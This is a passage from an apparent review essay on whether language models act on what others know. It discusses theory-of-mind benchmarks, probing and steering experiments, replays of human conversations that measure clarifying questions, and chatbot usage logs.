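| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that the character didn't know, yet in about a third of the stories it predicted she would act as if she knew. Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently.

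The researchers then showed three models their own answer to the awareness question before asking what the character would do. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o, from 58.2% to 89.5% for Llama 3.1 405B, and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Asking the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points for GPT-4o and Claude but didn't help Llama. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without taking into account that he couldn't know about the snake.

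This is close to the test proposed earlier for the use explanation, in which a model writes down what someone knows before it replies. It is more direct than the SynchToM experiment, where researchers supplied the user's belief, because here the helpful information was the model's own answer. Three models could evidently use that answer but did not until someone showed it to them.

However, the character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" to the awareness question gets full marks. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%, probably because the smaller model tended to answer "no". Reminding a model of its "no" would improve its next prediction even if the answer came from this tendency. Stories in which some characters know about the mould would show how much the stronger models had inferred.

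The judgement scores are harder to interpret. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o reached only 42.2% and Llama 25.8%, although Claude reached 84.1%. The question "Was that reasonable?" may have led some models to judge whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea, rather than to consider what Mary knew. Under Riemer and colleagues' definition, predicting Mary's next action is still literal theory of mind, because the model only answers a question. SimpleToM tests whether a model can use one inference to make the next, which is a necessary step towards acting on it.

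### Forecasting a conversation

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations between people, taken from counselling sessions, online emotional support, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In the first task, the models read part of a conversation and chose the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the forecasting task, they saw a profile of these mental states instead of the conversation, and chose which of four continuations fitted the profile.

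Most of the models identified at least 80% of the mental states. GPT-5 identified 93–95% of them, depending on the type of conversation, but scored only 15–17% on forecasting, where guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98–99% on mental states and 80–87% (about 83% on average) on forecasting. No other model scored above 40% on forecasting for any type of conversation.

Scores below 25% mean that something about the wrong continuations led the models to choose them. GPT-4o had written these to resemble the right one closely, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of its style may remain. When they took the wrong continuations from unrelated conversations instead, GPT-5 scored 95% on the counselling questions. Human checkers often disagreed about the original forecasting questions, and the researchers kept just over half of them. On a sample of 20 questions, a professional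 counsellor answered all of them correctly, while a researcher on the project and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 80%. The questions can evidently be answered, though the sample is small.

Yadav and colleagues also gave Gemini's written reasoning to two weaker models, after hiding any mention of the answer's letter. On the counselling questions, Mistral 24B improved from 6% to 60% and Mistral Nemo from 7% to 49%. GPT-5's reasoning raised their scores only to 7% and 12%. The researchers take this as evidence that Gemini's reasoning contains a method that other models can apply. A simpler possibility is that the weaker models followed Gemini's conclusions, since the text still explained which options it had eliminated and why. Gemini was usually right and GPT-5 usually wrong, so copying would produce the same pattern.

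Another check was meant to show that Gemini had not memorised the answers. The researchers changed each profile so that none of the continuations fitted, and Gemini correctly chose "none of the above" 80–95% of the time. But Mistral 24B did so 97–99% of the time, despite scoring very low on the original questions. A model that tends to reject every option can pass this check.

A chatbot can see the conversation, so it doesn't have to forecast from a profile alone. Yadav and colleagues removed the dialogue because its topic and wording might reveal the answer, but a chatbot can use those clues. The models did better as the researchers restored more of the dialogue. DialToM therefore shows that most models make poor use of an isolated description of someone's mind, but it is weaker evidence of how they would reply to that person.

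### Acting on what others know

In *EnactToM*, models must act in a simulated house, where two or more agents, usually three, have to move objects or open and close things. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms, and can send only a limited number of messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs on, but only another can reach it. At the end, the researchers ask the agents what the others know.

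None of the seven models completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, though on average they answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. This comparison holds the tasks to a stricter standard than the questions. On a single attempt, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks on average. They answered about 16% of the belief questions correctly on all three attempts. The gap between answering and acting is smaller when both are held to the same standard, but it is still large.

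On the standard tasks, the gap mostly disappears. Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of them on a single attempt but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. Five of the seven models did at least as well at acting as at answering. One reason may be that success depends only on where the objects end up, so agents can sometimes succeed without knowing what their partners know. The way the researchers made the hard tasks also made a gap more likely. They had an AI program write new tasks from examples, and 90% of its examples for the hard set were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This selects for tasks that are harder to carry out without making the belief questions harder.

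The researchers attributed 37 of the 40 failures they examined to poor coordination of knowledge. In one case, an agent revealed the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent opened a fridge but never told the partners who needed to know. In a third, an agent used its first message on someone it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could reach.

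Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) found in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* that models performed much better when they had to change what others believed. Their test puts the model inside a story like Sally and Anne's. If the goal is for Sally to believe wrongly that the marble is in the basket, the model can let her see it there, send her out of the room, and then move it. The model can move people and objects but can't persuade anyone by talking to them. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

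Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people each attempted 15. GPT-5 completed about 80% and was the only model to outperform the human group. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about the same beliefs. A model passed this version of a task only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed in each version.

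| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, but not on the same tasks. It completed 74 tasks for which it had failed the questions, and failed 62 for which it had answered all the questions correctly. Its answers about a situation therefore did not reliably predict whether it could act in that situation.

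The comparison with people is less exact because the human participants dragged pictures around a screen while the models worked with text, and the participants may not have been very motivated. However, they were more consistent than the models when the setting changed, for example from a hotel to a military base. The task is easier than real life because the characters always go where the model sends them.

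### Planning or mind-reading

The models in the middle of the table could answer questions about beliefs but couldn't bring those same beliefs about. This may be a planning problem. A model can answer questions one at a time, but to act, it has to find a series of moves that achieves every goal together. Moving Sally to achieve one goal may let her see something that prevents another.

*EnactToM* partly controls for failures that don't come from misjudging what others know. Before accepting a task, the researchers gave every agent all the private information and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this step, 51% of the tasks would have been physically impossible. The control rules out many failures to find a room or pick up an object. But agents that already have all the information don't need to plan who should tell whom, in what order, with only a few messages. An agent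 that messages the wrong partner may therefore have misjudged what that partner knows or just planned badly. The researchers asked their belief questions only at the end, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent had already worked out what its partners knew when it chose whom to tell.

Difficulty with planning can't explain the SimpleToM results, since a two-sentence story with two possible answers requires almost no planning. GPT-5 still made the wrong prediction for about a third of those stories, although it did well on Slater and colleagues' much longer tasks. This may be because Slater and colleagues tell the model exactly which beliefs to produce, whereas the SimpleToM question about Mary's next move doesn't mention beliefs. GPT-5 may be good at working with beliefs when prompted to consider them, but worse at identifying when they matter.

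A request for a cover letter doesn't mention beliefs either, and it doesn't need a long plan, because the chatbot only has to decide whether to ask a question before it writes. In both respects, the request is more like the question about Mary than like the tasks in the simulated house.

### Choosing words for a particular listener

Acting on what someone knows includes choosing words that this person will understand. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested this with a task based on the board game Dixit. One player secretly picks a picture and gives a clue, then the others try to identify the picture. The clue-giver scores only if some, but not all, of the others guess correctly, so a good clue has to suit some listeners and not others.

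The models' clues were usually too obvious. GPT-5's clues gave the picture away to every other player about 75% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did so about 59% of the time. For example, GPT-5's clue for a picture of a dragon with several heads was "Too many heads of department".

Ahuja and colleagues then gave two of the four players the same set of stories and told each which other player had them, so the pair had common ground to use in their clues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, picked a picture of a turkey and referred to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories. The strongest models gave 30–50% fewer obvious clues, but they still often mentioned a story in a way that gave away the picture to players who had never read it.

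In a further experiment, two models had the same stories, but the researchers didn't always tell them so. GPT-5 referred to a story in 93% of its clues when told and in only 20% when not told. Its written reasoning showed awareness of the shared stories in 91% of cases when told and 10% when not. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the stories in 83% of its clues even when not told they were shared, and scored slightly better than before. But its reasoning showed in only 5% of cases that it was aware the other player had them. It seems to have used the stories because it had them available.

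Gemini's result illustrates the difference between sharing knowledge and knowing that it is shared, a distinction Barr and Keysar raised about human conversation. The score alone would have suggested that Gemini was using common ground. The models may also have had little chance to infer what the others had read, because they could remember only the last three rounds.

Models may give obvious clues because developers train chatbots to be clear, and in most conversations there is nobody who should fail to understand. Such clues therefore aren't necessarily a sign of poor theory of mind. In another game, the models had to help a teammate guess a position on a scale, such as between "ephemeral" and "permanent", more accurately than the opposing team. They succeeded only about a third of the time. Ahuja and colleagues thought that the models more often misjudged how the teammate would interpret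 a clue than failed to connect it with a shared story. That looks more like a lack of ability than a failure to use it, although this rests on the researchers' reading of examples.

### Looking inside the models

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may contain information that doesn't appear in its answer. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, usually a simple classifier, to predict it from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes too.

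Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did both with Mistral 7B. In one of their stories, Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while she isn't looking. For the statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", one probe predicted whether it was true in the story and another whether Noor believed it. Each calculated a probability

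p = σ(w · x + b),

where x is a set of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of Mistral's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Probes on many heads could predict what was true. Most could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. Mistral nevertheless answered only 33% of false-belief questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 66% when the researchers shifted the activations in the direction that the probes associated with a character holding a false belief. Random shifts of the same kind had no effect.

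The intervention also lowered accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%, which would happen if it simply made the model favour untrue statements. But Mistral did improve, answering both versions of a story correctly 58% of the time, up from 31%. DeepSeek 7B's false-belief score rose from 47% to 74%, but its score for answering both versions correctly stayed at 37–38%. Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction they had found with belief questions to questions about what a character would do next, and Mistral's accuracy in false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%. This is modest evidence for the use explanation, since the model contained at least some information about beliefs that had too little influence on its answers.

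*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama 3 70B correctly answers questions about what a character believes. In a story where Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, the model marks each person, container and drink as first or second, and stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the word "coffee". When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model uses her mark and the cup's to find that the answer is the second drink, then looks back to retrieve the word "coffee".

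Prakash and colleagues confirmed this by transferring activations from another story, in which the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink. Transferring them in the model's late layers changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Transferring them in somewhat earlier layers changed it to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The activations from the earlier layers must have carried the instruction to find the first drink, which was beer in the original story. If a story states that Bob can see what Carla does, another lookup adds her actions to what he knows.

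These experiments go beyond decoding, because changing the stored information changed the answer as the researchers had predicted. However, they used only 80 stories at a time, all of which the model already answered correctly. The text also stated who could see whom, so the model didn't have to infer this from a transparent bag or an open door. The same lookup would work for questions that have nothing to do with minds, such as which person owns which container.

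Research on chatbot users themselves has concentrated on who they are rather than what they believe. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to decode a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. The probes were 94–98% accurate, but this was on conversations in which language models played the users and were instructed to make the relevant attribute show. Changing the activations changed the chatbot's advice. It initially offered a user both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

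Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, questions what accuracy figures like these prove. A probe's score means little unless we know how well the same thing could be predicted from simple features of the text. Garg calls this the floor, and the best possible prediction from all the available information the ceiling. The useful measure is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0.6 covers only a quarter of the distance between a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, but more than 80% of the distance between a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7. Garg compared the results of four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, with a floor based on the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. High accuracy alone therefore can't show that a model has formed its own picture of the user.

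The change in the flight advice is separate evidence, of a kind Garg's measure doesn't test for. It shows that the chatbot's answers can depend on these activations, at least when researchers alter them strongly enough, but not how much the activations affect an ordinary reply. Education is the closest of the four attributes to what a user knows, but it is also a very rough guide to that knowledge. A chatbot could represent the applicant as a graduate, and even adjust the complexity of its language to match, without representing that she doesn't know what the hospital's recruiters want.

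## Putting a model into recorded human conversations

Games and simulated houses can test whether a model acts on what others know, but they don't show how it treats someone who has come for help. One way to study this is to stop a recorded conversation just before one person speaks, have a model write the next message, and compare it with the message the person sent. Shaikh and colleagues used this method in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, released in 2023 and presented at a computational linguistics conference in 2024.

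*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, still cites the result as evidence that language models produce far fewer grounding acts than people do. But the original experiment mainly used GPT-3.5, so the rates describe chatbots of 2023.

### How the replay works

Shaikh and colleagues used three collections of typed conversations in English. In the first, crowd workers who had completed a tutorial on emotional support help other people with their problems. The second contains one-to-one English lessons in a chatroom. In the third, one crowd worker tries to persuade another to give some of their pay to charity. The supporter, teacher or persuader is the expert in each conversation. The researchers drew 100 conversations from each collection and cut them to the collection's median length of 22 messages for support, 92 for lessons and 20 for persuasion.

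At each of the expert's turns, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and a brief instruction, such as to role-play a therapist, and wrote the expert's next message. This message was not added to the conversation, so the history GPT-3.5 received at later turns contained only what the two people had written. Each expert message therefore has a GPT-3.5 counterpart based on the same history, and differences between the two can't come from differences in what the other person said.

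In one lesson, a student wrote that she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher checked what she meant by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" In the teacher's place, GPT-3.5 wrote, "That's great to hear!" and told her that leading a class is a big responsibility.

GPT-4 then labelled the messages as follow-ups, acknowledgements, clarifications or none of these. Two of the researchers had labelled some of the human conversations by hand. Compared with their labels, GPT-4's scored 0.89 on average, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. The score for clarifications in the support conversations was lower, at 0.75, but the test set contained only five such clarifications.

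### Counting acts and matching their timing

A model could ask as many questions as a person and still ask them at the wrong moments. A model that asked something at every turn would do very well on a simple count and would be exhausting to talk to. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, treating the human and the model as two raters who decide at each turn whether to use a particular act:

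κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. If the two had chosen when to ask independently, they would still have agreed on about 67% of turns, mostly because neither asked anything. Their kappa of 0.12 means they agreed on about 71%. Raw agreement is even more misleading for clarifications. GPT-3.5 never asked for one in the support conversations, so it matched the supporters on the 97% of turns where they didn't ask for one either, but its kappa was 0.

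The table gives the percentage of expert turns that contained each act.

| Conversations | Act | People | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Follow-up | 27.9 | 10.8 | 0.12 |
| Support | Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Support | Clarification | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Lessons | Follow-up | 12.0 | 11.6 | 0.17 |
| Lessons | Acknowledgement | 16.6 | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| Lessons | Clarification | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
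| Persuasion | Follow-up | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| Persuasion | Acknowledgement | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| Persuasion | Clarification | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain grounding acts than people's. This is the mean of the reductions for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarifications (84.8%). The clarification figure comes from the lessons alone, since GPT-3.5 asked for none in the other two collections. The gap also varied between collections. In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups almost as often as the teachers did. A simple average of the table's follow-up reductions across the three collections is about 48%, well below the reported 64.3%.

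The gap in acknowledgements partly reflects the length of GPT-3.5's messages, because the 2023 count excluded messages that did more than acknowledge. GPT-3.5 told the woman whose friends were upset about her new job, "I can understand why that would make you feel down", but then gave advice, so its message didn't count. The difference is still real, because a supporter who stops after "I see" gives the other person a chance to say more.

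The researchers also read 160 cases in which the human used a grounding act and GPT-3.5 didn't. Among those they could classify, 44% were acknowledgements that showed empathy, 39% were follow-ups and only 17% were clarifications, which are attempts to prevent a misunderstanding. Weak theory of mind could explain why a model fails to notice an ambiguity, but it is a less obvious explanation for missing acknowledgements such as "I see".

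### What training changed

Shaikh and colleagues replayed the support conversations with other models to look for causes. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of turns with the given act, followed by kappa in brackets. The kappas for people come from a separate comparison of one person with another.

| Writer | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 (0.36) | 12.9 (0.29) | 3.1 (0.48) |
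| GPT-3.5-instruct | 29.4 (0.22) | 1.5 (0.06) | 0.1 (0.00) |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 (0.12) | 1.1 (0.03) | 0.0 (0.00) |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 (0.11) | 1.2 (0.11) | 0.4 (−0.01) |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 20.0 (0.18) | 12.1 (0.27) | 0.5 (0.12) |
| Mistral 7B, then preference-optimised | 16.0 (0.15) | 19.1 (0.19) | 0.9 (0.10) |
| Llama 7B, pretrained | 15.6 (0.18) | 15.3 (0.23) | 3.0 (0.14) |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned | 15.2 (0.19) | 16.7 (0.29) | 2.2 (0.14) |
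| Llama 7B, then preference-optimised | 11.2 (0.12) | 16.1 (0.18) | 2.1 (0.05) |

GPT-3.5-instruct, which OpenAI trained with an older procedure, asked follow-up questions about as often as people did. GPT-4 asked less than half as many, although it is the stronger model and did better than the GPT-3.5 models on false-belief stories. If models asked few questions because they were bad at representing other minds, GPT-4 should have asked more than GPT-3.5-instruct.

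OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to explain the difference, so Shaikh and colleagues trained a model themselves. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations, saving ten versions along the way. They saved ten more during preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated preferences, and replayed the recorded conversations with all twenty versions. Kappa showed no trend during fine-tuning but fell for all three acts during preference optimisation. In that second stage, the correlation between the amount of training and kappa was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements, where −1 would be a perfectly steady decline.

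The preference data may explain this. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. These figures include every kind of question, and raters may have rejected those answers for unrelated faults. Even then, training against a whole answer can still discourage the questions in it.

Preference optimisation made Mistral ask fewer follow-ups but acknowledge more often than before, and more often than people do. Clarifications also rose, though they remained rare. The three acts together rose from about 33% of turns to 36%. According to the paper's abstract, training on preference data reduces grounding acts, which is true of Mistral's follow-ups but not of its total. The timing of all three acts matched people's less well after preference optimisation. These declines between the two Mistral rows are smaller than the margins of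 error, so the trend across the ten versions is better evidence, although all ten come from a single training run.

The Llama models are a partial check, because their preference data came from people. Follow-ups fell by about a quarter and the other two acts hardly changed, but kappa fell for all three. A second method of preference optimisation gave similar results, except that clarifications became slightly more frequent.

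These experiments support the incentive explanation, at least for follow-ups, because further training on preferences made two different models ask fewer of them. They are also evidence against the idea that a model needs a good grasp of other minds to ask for clarification at all, because Llama 7B, a small model with no chatbot training, asked as often as people did. But its timing was much worse, and poor inference about the other person could be one reason. Shaikh and colleagues didn't measure theory of mind before and after training, so they can't rule out that preference optimisation damaged it.

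Preference optimisation also can't explain why Mistral asked for so few clarifications before this training. Shaikh and colleagues found a question in only 11.83% of the example conversations they used for fine-tuning, so Mistral may have imitated assistants that rarely asked questions.

### Telling the model to ask

If a model can tell when to ask a question but usually answers instead, an instruction might be enough to change its behaviour. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify ambiguities, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge what the person said, "like a trained therapist", without overdoing it.

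GPT-3.5 overused follow-ups, which rose from 10.8% of turns to 42.3%, about one and a half times the human rate. Acknowledgements rose from 1.1% to 2.5%, and clarifications from none to 1.2%. Shaikh and colleagues judged that agreement with people had improved very little and concluded that prompting alone would not easily close the gap.

That is fair for acknowledgements, whose kappa only went from 0.03 to 0.05, but too harsh for follow-ups. Their kappa more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, which was the highest of any model in the experiment and closer to the 0.36 between two people. An instruction can't teach a model to infer what someone means, so GPT-3.5 must already have been able to tell, to some extent, when a follow-up was due without using that ability. Both the use and incentive explanations would predict this.

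For clarifications, kappa fell from 0 to −0.02, which the researchers describe as significantly worse than chance, but the number of cases is tiny. The 100 conversations contain about 1,100 supporter turns, so the humans asked for clarification about 34 times and GPT-3.5 about 13 times. Kappa would be −0.02 if none of those turns coincided, and by chance we would expect less than one to coincide. The result gives no sign that GPT-3.5 knew when to clarify, but it is very weak evidence that the model didn't.

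### The human reply as a standard

A model's kappa is higher when it asks questions at the same points as the person in the recorded conversation. Another person might have said something else, and Shaikh and colleagues tested how often this happens. They showed 50 of the support conversations to people who worked as therapists or counsellors, and two of them independently wrote the next message for each. Their kappa was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications, though the last figure is based on only four clarifications. A realistic target for a model is therefore well below 1. The fine-tuned Mistral and Llama models came close to that target for acknowledgements.

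The original replies may also be a poor standard of quality. *HEART* (2026) used 300 dialogue histories based on the same collection of support conversations. Its researchers had altered some of them to make the person angry or resistant to help. New human writers and 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the next message. Raters preferred the model's message to the new writer's in 46.8% of comparisons and the writer's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. The original crowd workers' replies came last on the leaderboard, below all the models.

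A model that doesn't match those replies could therefore be doing something better. But *HEART* has the same weakness as the preference data that Shaikh and colleagues criticise. Its raters judged a single message, which puts a short question at a disadvantage beside a warm, fluent paragraph. The *HEART* researchers warn that an empathic-sounding reply may change nothing for the person who receives it. Some of them work for Hippocratic AI, whose model came second.

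Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, give examples in which a model's question would probably have been more useful than what the person did. They replayed conversations from a Minecraft building task in which an "architect" who can see the target structure gives instructions to a "builder" who can't. One architect asked for "the same thing on the other side". The human builder went ahead, misunderstood, and had to redo a lot of work. Given the same instruction, a model asked whether it should mirror the blocks across a particular plane.

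In 16 places where it was unclear which object an architect meant, human builders never asked about the ambiguity directly. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question five times. People preferred to place some blocks and then check with "like that?", which is sensible when a mistake is quick to fix. None of the models did this. The models' instructions required them to ask if anything was unclear, so their questions don't show what they would do unprompted.

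### Replays with later models

None of these later studies repeats the 2023 count of three acts on current models, but they show that newer models sometimes ask more questions than people do. The kind of question therefore matters more than the number.

In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) say that Mohapatra's 2024 tests found that models could perform some grounding acts, such as acknowledgements, when only the last few utterances mattered. They doubt that this amounts to understanding, since a model can acknowledge something and later fail to use it.

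Madge and colleagues tested whether reasoning leads models to generate more questions. In their replays, Llama 2 13B generated 276 questions by default, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when also shown an example of step-by-step thinking. The example ended in a clarifying question, so the last increase may be imitation. Llama 3.2 3B, which they count among the newer reasoning-oriented models, generated 278, almost the same number as Llama 2 by default.

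*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compares how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, replied to the same mistakes by pupils. The models were generally less likely than the experts to press pupils to explain their reasoning or reconsider an answer, and their replies were longer and more polite. Human annotators still rated the larger models' replies almost as highly as the experts' and well above the novices'. Among replies to the same mistake, those that pressed for reasoning or accuracy tended to get higher ratings, while more polite ones got lower ratings. The larger models evidently made up for asking less by explaining well, but the annotators judged only what each reply offered the pupil, not whether the pupil learned from it.

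*TeachLM* (2025) found a different problem in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. When human tutors asked questions, they asked about 1.5 per turn and then waited, while the models asked three or four at once. Even so, the models were worse than the tutors at learning about a student's background. For example, human tutors almost always checked a student's coding experience before a project that involved coding, and the models did so less reliably. Counting questions would have made the models look better at grounding than the tutors, even though they more often left out an important question.

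The setting also affects how many questions a model asks. *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction* (Maitra, French and von der Wense, 2025) replayed telephone calls between strangers using Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are no newer than the models in the 2023 study. The prompt told the models that they were human and talking to a stranger. About 27% of Llama 2's utterances and 29% of Mistral's were yes-or-no questions, compared with 18% of the people's. Models of that generation could evidently ask many questions when the role called for small talk instead of help, though many such questions don't check understanding.

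### Taking over someone else's conversation

A model's replies don't affect the rest of a recorded conversation. If the model misunderstands the student, the teacher's real question and the student's answer replace its reply in the next turn, so the misunderstanding doesn't carry forward. The model also starts from common ground that two people have already built, so it may need to ask less than it would in its own conversation. Replay can show what a model does at a given moment, but not whether its questions would have helped or whether its mistakes would have accumulated.

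For this reason, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) left replayed messages out of part of their analysis in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. They instead analyzed 322 conversations in which people had sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 70B. The models asked questions in 25–34% of their turns, compared with 42% for human supporters in a separate set of conversations. The gap therefore also appears when models conduct the whole conversation, but the two sets involved different people and problems, a difference that replay avoids.

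Zhan and colleagues also found that when a model used a particular move, such as giving advice, it used it again in its next turn about half the time, while human supporters did so about a quarter of the time. Replay would have hidden this habit because the previous turn always comes from a person, so the model has no move of its own to repeat.

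## Logs of people using chatbots, and the RIFTS benchmark

Logs of real use show how people react to a chatbot's replies, which replayed conversations do not. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) counted the grounding acts of users and chatbots in two large sets of logs. They then used one set to build RIFTS, a benchmark that tests whether models ask questions when they should.

### Who checks understanding

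The first set, WildChat, comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Shaikh and colleagues used 55,344 of these conversations, one per user. They also used 13,100 conversations from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. For comparison, they added 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person, playing the assistant, helps another with tasks such as booking a hotel.

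GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages. The researchers checked its labels against 30 conversations they had labelled by hand, and it scored 0.75 out of 1 on average. Its score for clarifications was 0.67, based on only seven examples.

Users clarified in 6% of their turns and chatbots in 2%. Users also made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as chatbots. In 45% of chatbot turns, the chatbot gave more than the user had asked for, such as a plan for a story as well as the story. About 23% of users' turns corrected the chatbot or restated an earlier request, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ.

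These figures compare chatbots with their users, who have a different role. A user might follow up with "Can you make it longer?", but a chatbot has little reason to ask its user for a longer message. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ are a better comparison, and they clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the chatbots. The logs therefore don't show that chatbots clarify less than a person would in the same role. But booking a hotel leaves less to clarify than writing a cover letter, so people doing the chatbots' tasks might clarify more often than the people in MultiWOZ did.

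The evidence is stronger for the other acts. Human assistants gave more than they were asked for in only 5% of their turns, and users in MultiWOZ followed up only 1.7 times as often as the assistants did.

Some users give up on a conversation and start again. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or restating a request from the previous 30 minutes. The figure is approximate because WildChat identifies users by a scrambled form of their internet address, which several people may share. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a later study of a larger WildChat release, excluded 677,000 conversations that probably came from shared networks, but still advises caution about results for individual users. Users may also repeat a request because they liked the first answer and want another.

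WildChat's users aren't typical either. They found the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) also notes that heavy users are more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's chatbot.

### Whether one failure causes the next

Shaikh and colleagues also found that misunderstandings tend to follow one another. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn signalled a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start of a conversation, but 0.30 if the previous turn had signalled one. In Bing Chat, the corresponding probabilities were 0.08 and 0.32.

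One failure could cause another in the way *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes. If a model silently assumes something early, every later turn builds on that assumption, and the user may notice only in the final answer. Suppose a chatbot assumes the job applicant is newly qualified. She corrects the opening paragraph, but the chatbot keeps the assumption in the rest of the letter, so she has to correct that too.

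But the same numbers could arise if no failure ever caused another. Suppose 20% of requests are hard for the chatbot, and users signal trouble in 40% of turns about them but in only 5% of turns about the others. The overall rate is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12.

Once a user has signalled trouble, the request is probably a hard one, with a probability of 0.08 / 0.12, or two-thirds. The chance of trouble in the next turn is then

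2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.28,

which is close to the 0.30 in WildChat. Differences between users would have the same effect, since some people complain more readily than others. Signs of success also ran together in WildChat, rising from 0.32 to 0.47 after an earlier success, as we would expect if some conversations were simply easier than others.

The comparison is also weak because it compares the second turn of troubled conversations with the first turn of all conversations. A comparison with the second turn of conversations that had started well would be more useful. The number of conversations behind the 0.30 is also unclear, because the paper's data table lists exactly two messages per conversation in all three collections, and some conversations must have been longer. To test whether early failures cause later ones, researchers would need to prevent some early failures at random,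 for instance by having the chatbot ask a question first, and compare how the conversations continue.

### Predicting trouble from the request

A chatbot that could predict trouble might avoid it by asking the user a question first. Shaikh and colleagues trained a forecaster to predict, from a request alone, what the user would do after receiving an answer. After each user message in WildChat, they inserted a marker for the kind of act in the user's next message. For example, if someone wrote "Help me with this" and then had to correct the reply, the request was followed by the marker for trouble. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these marked conversations, with equal numbers of each outcome. Given a new request, the forecaster predicts the user's next act by assigning a probability to each marker.

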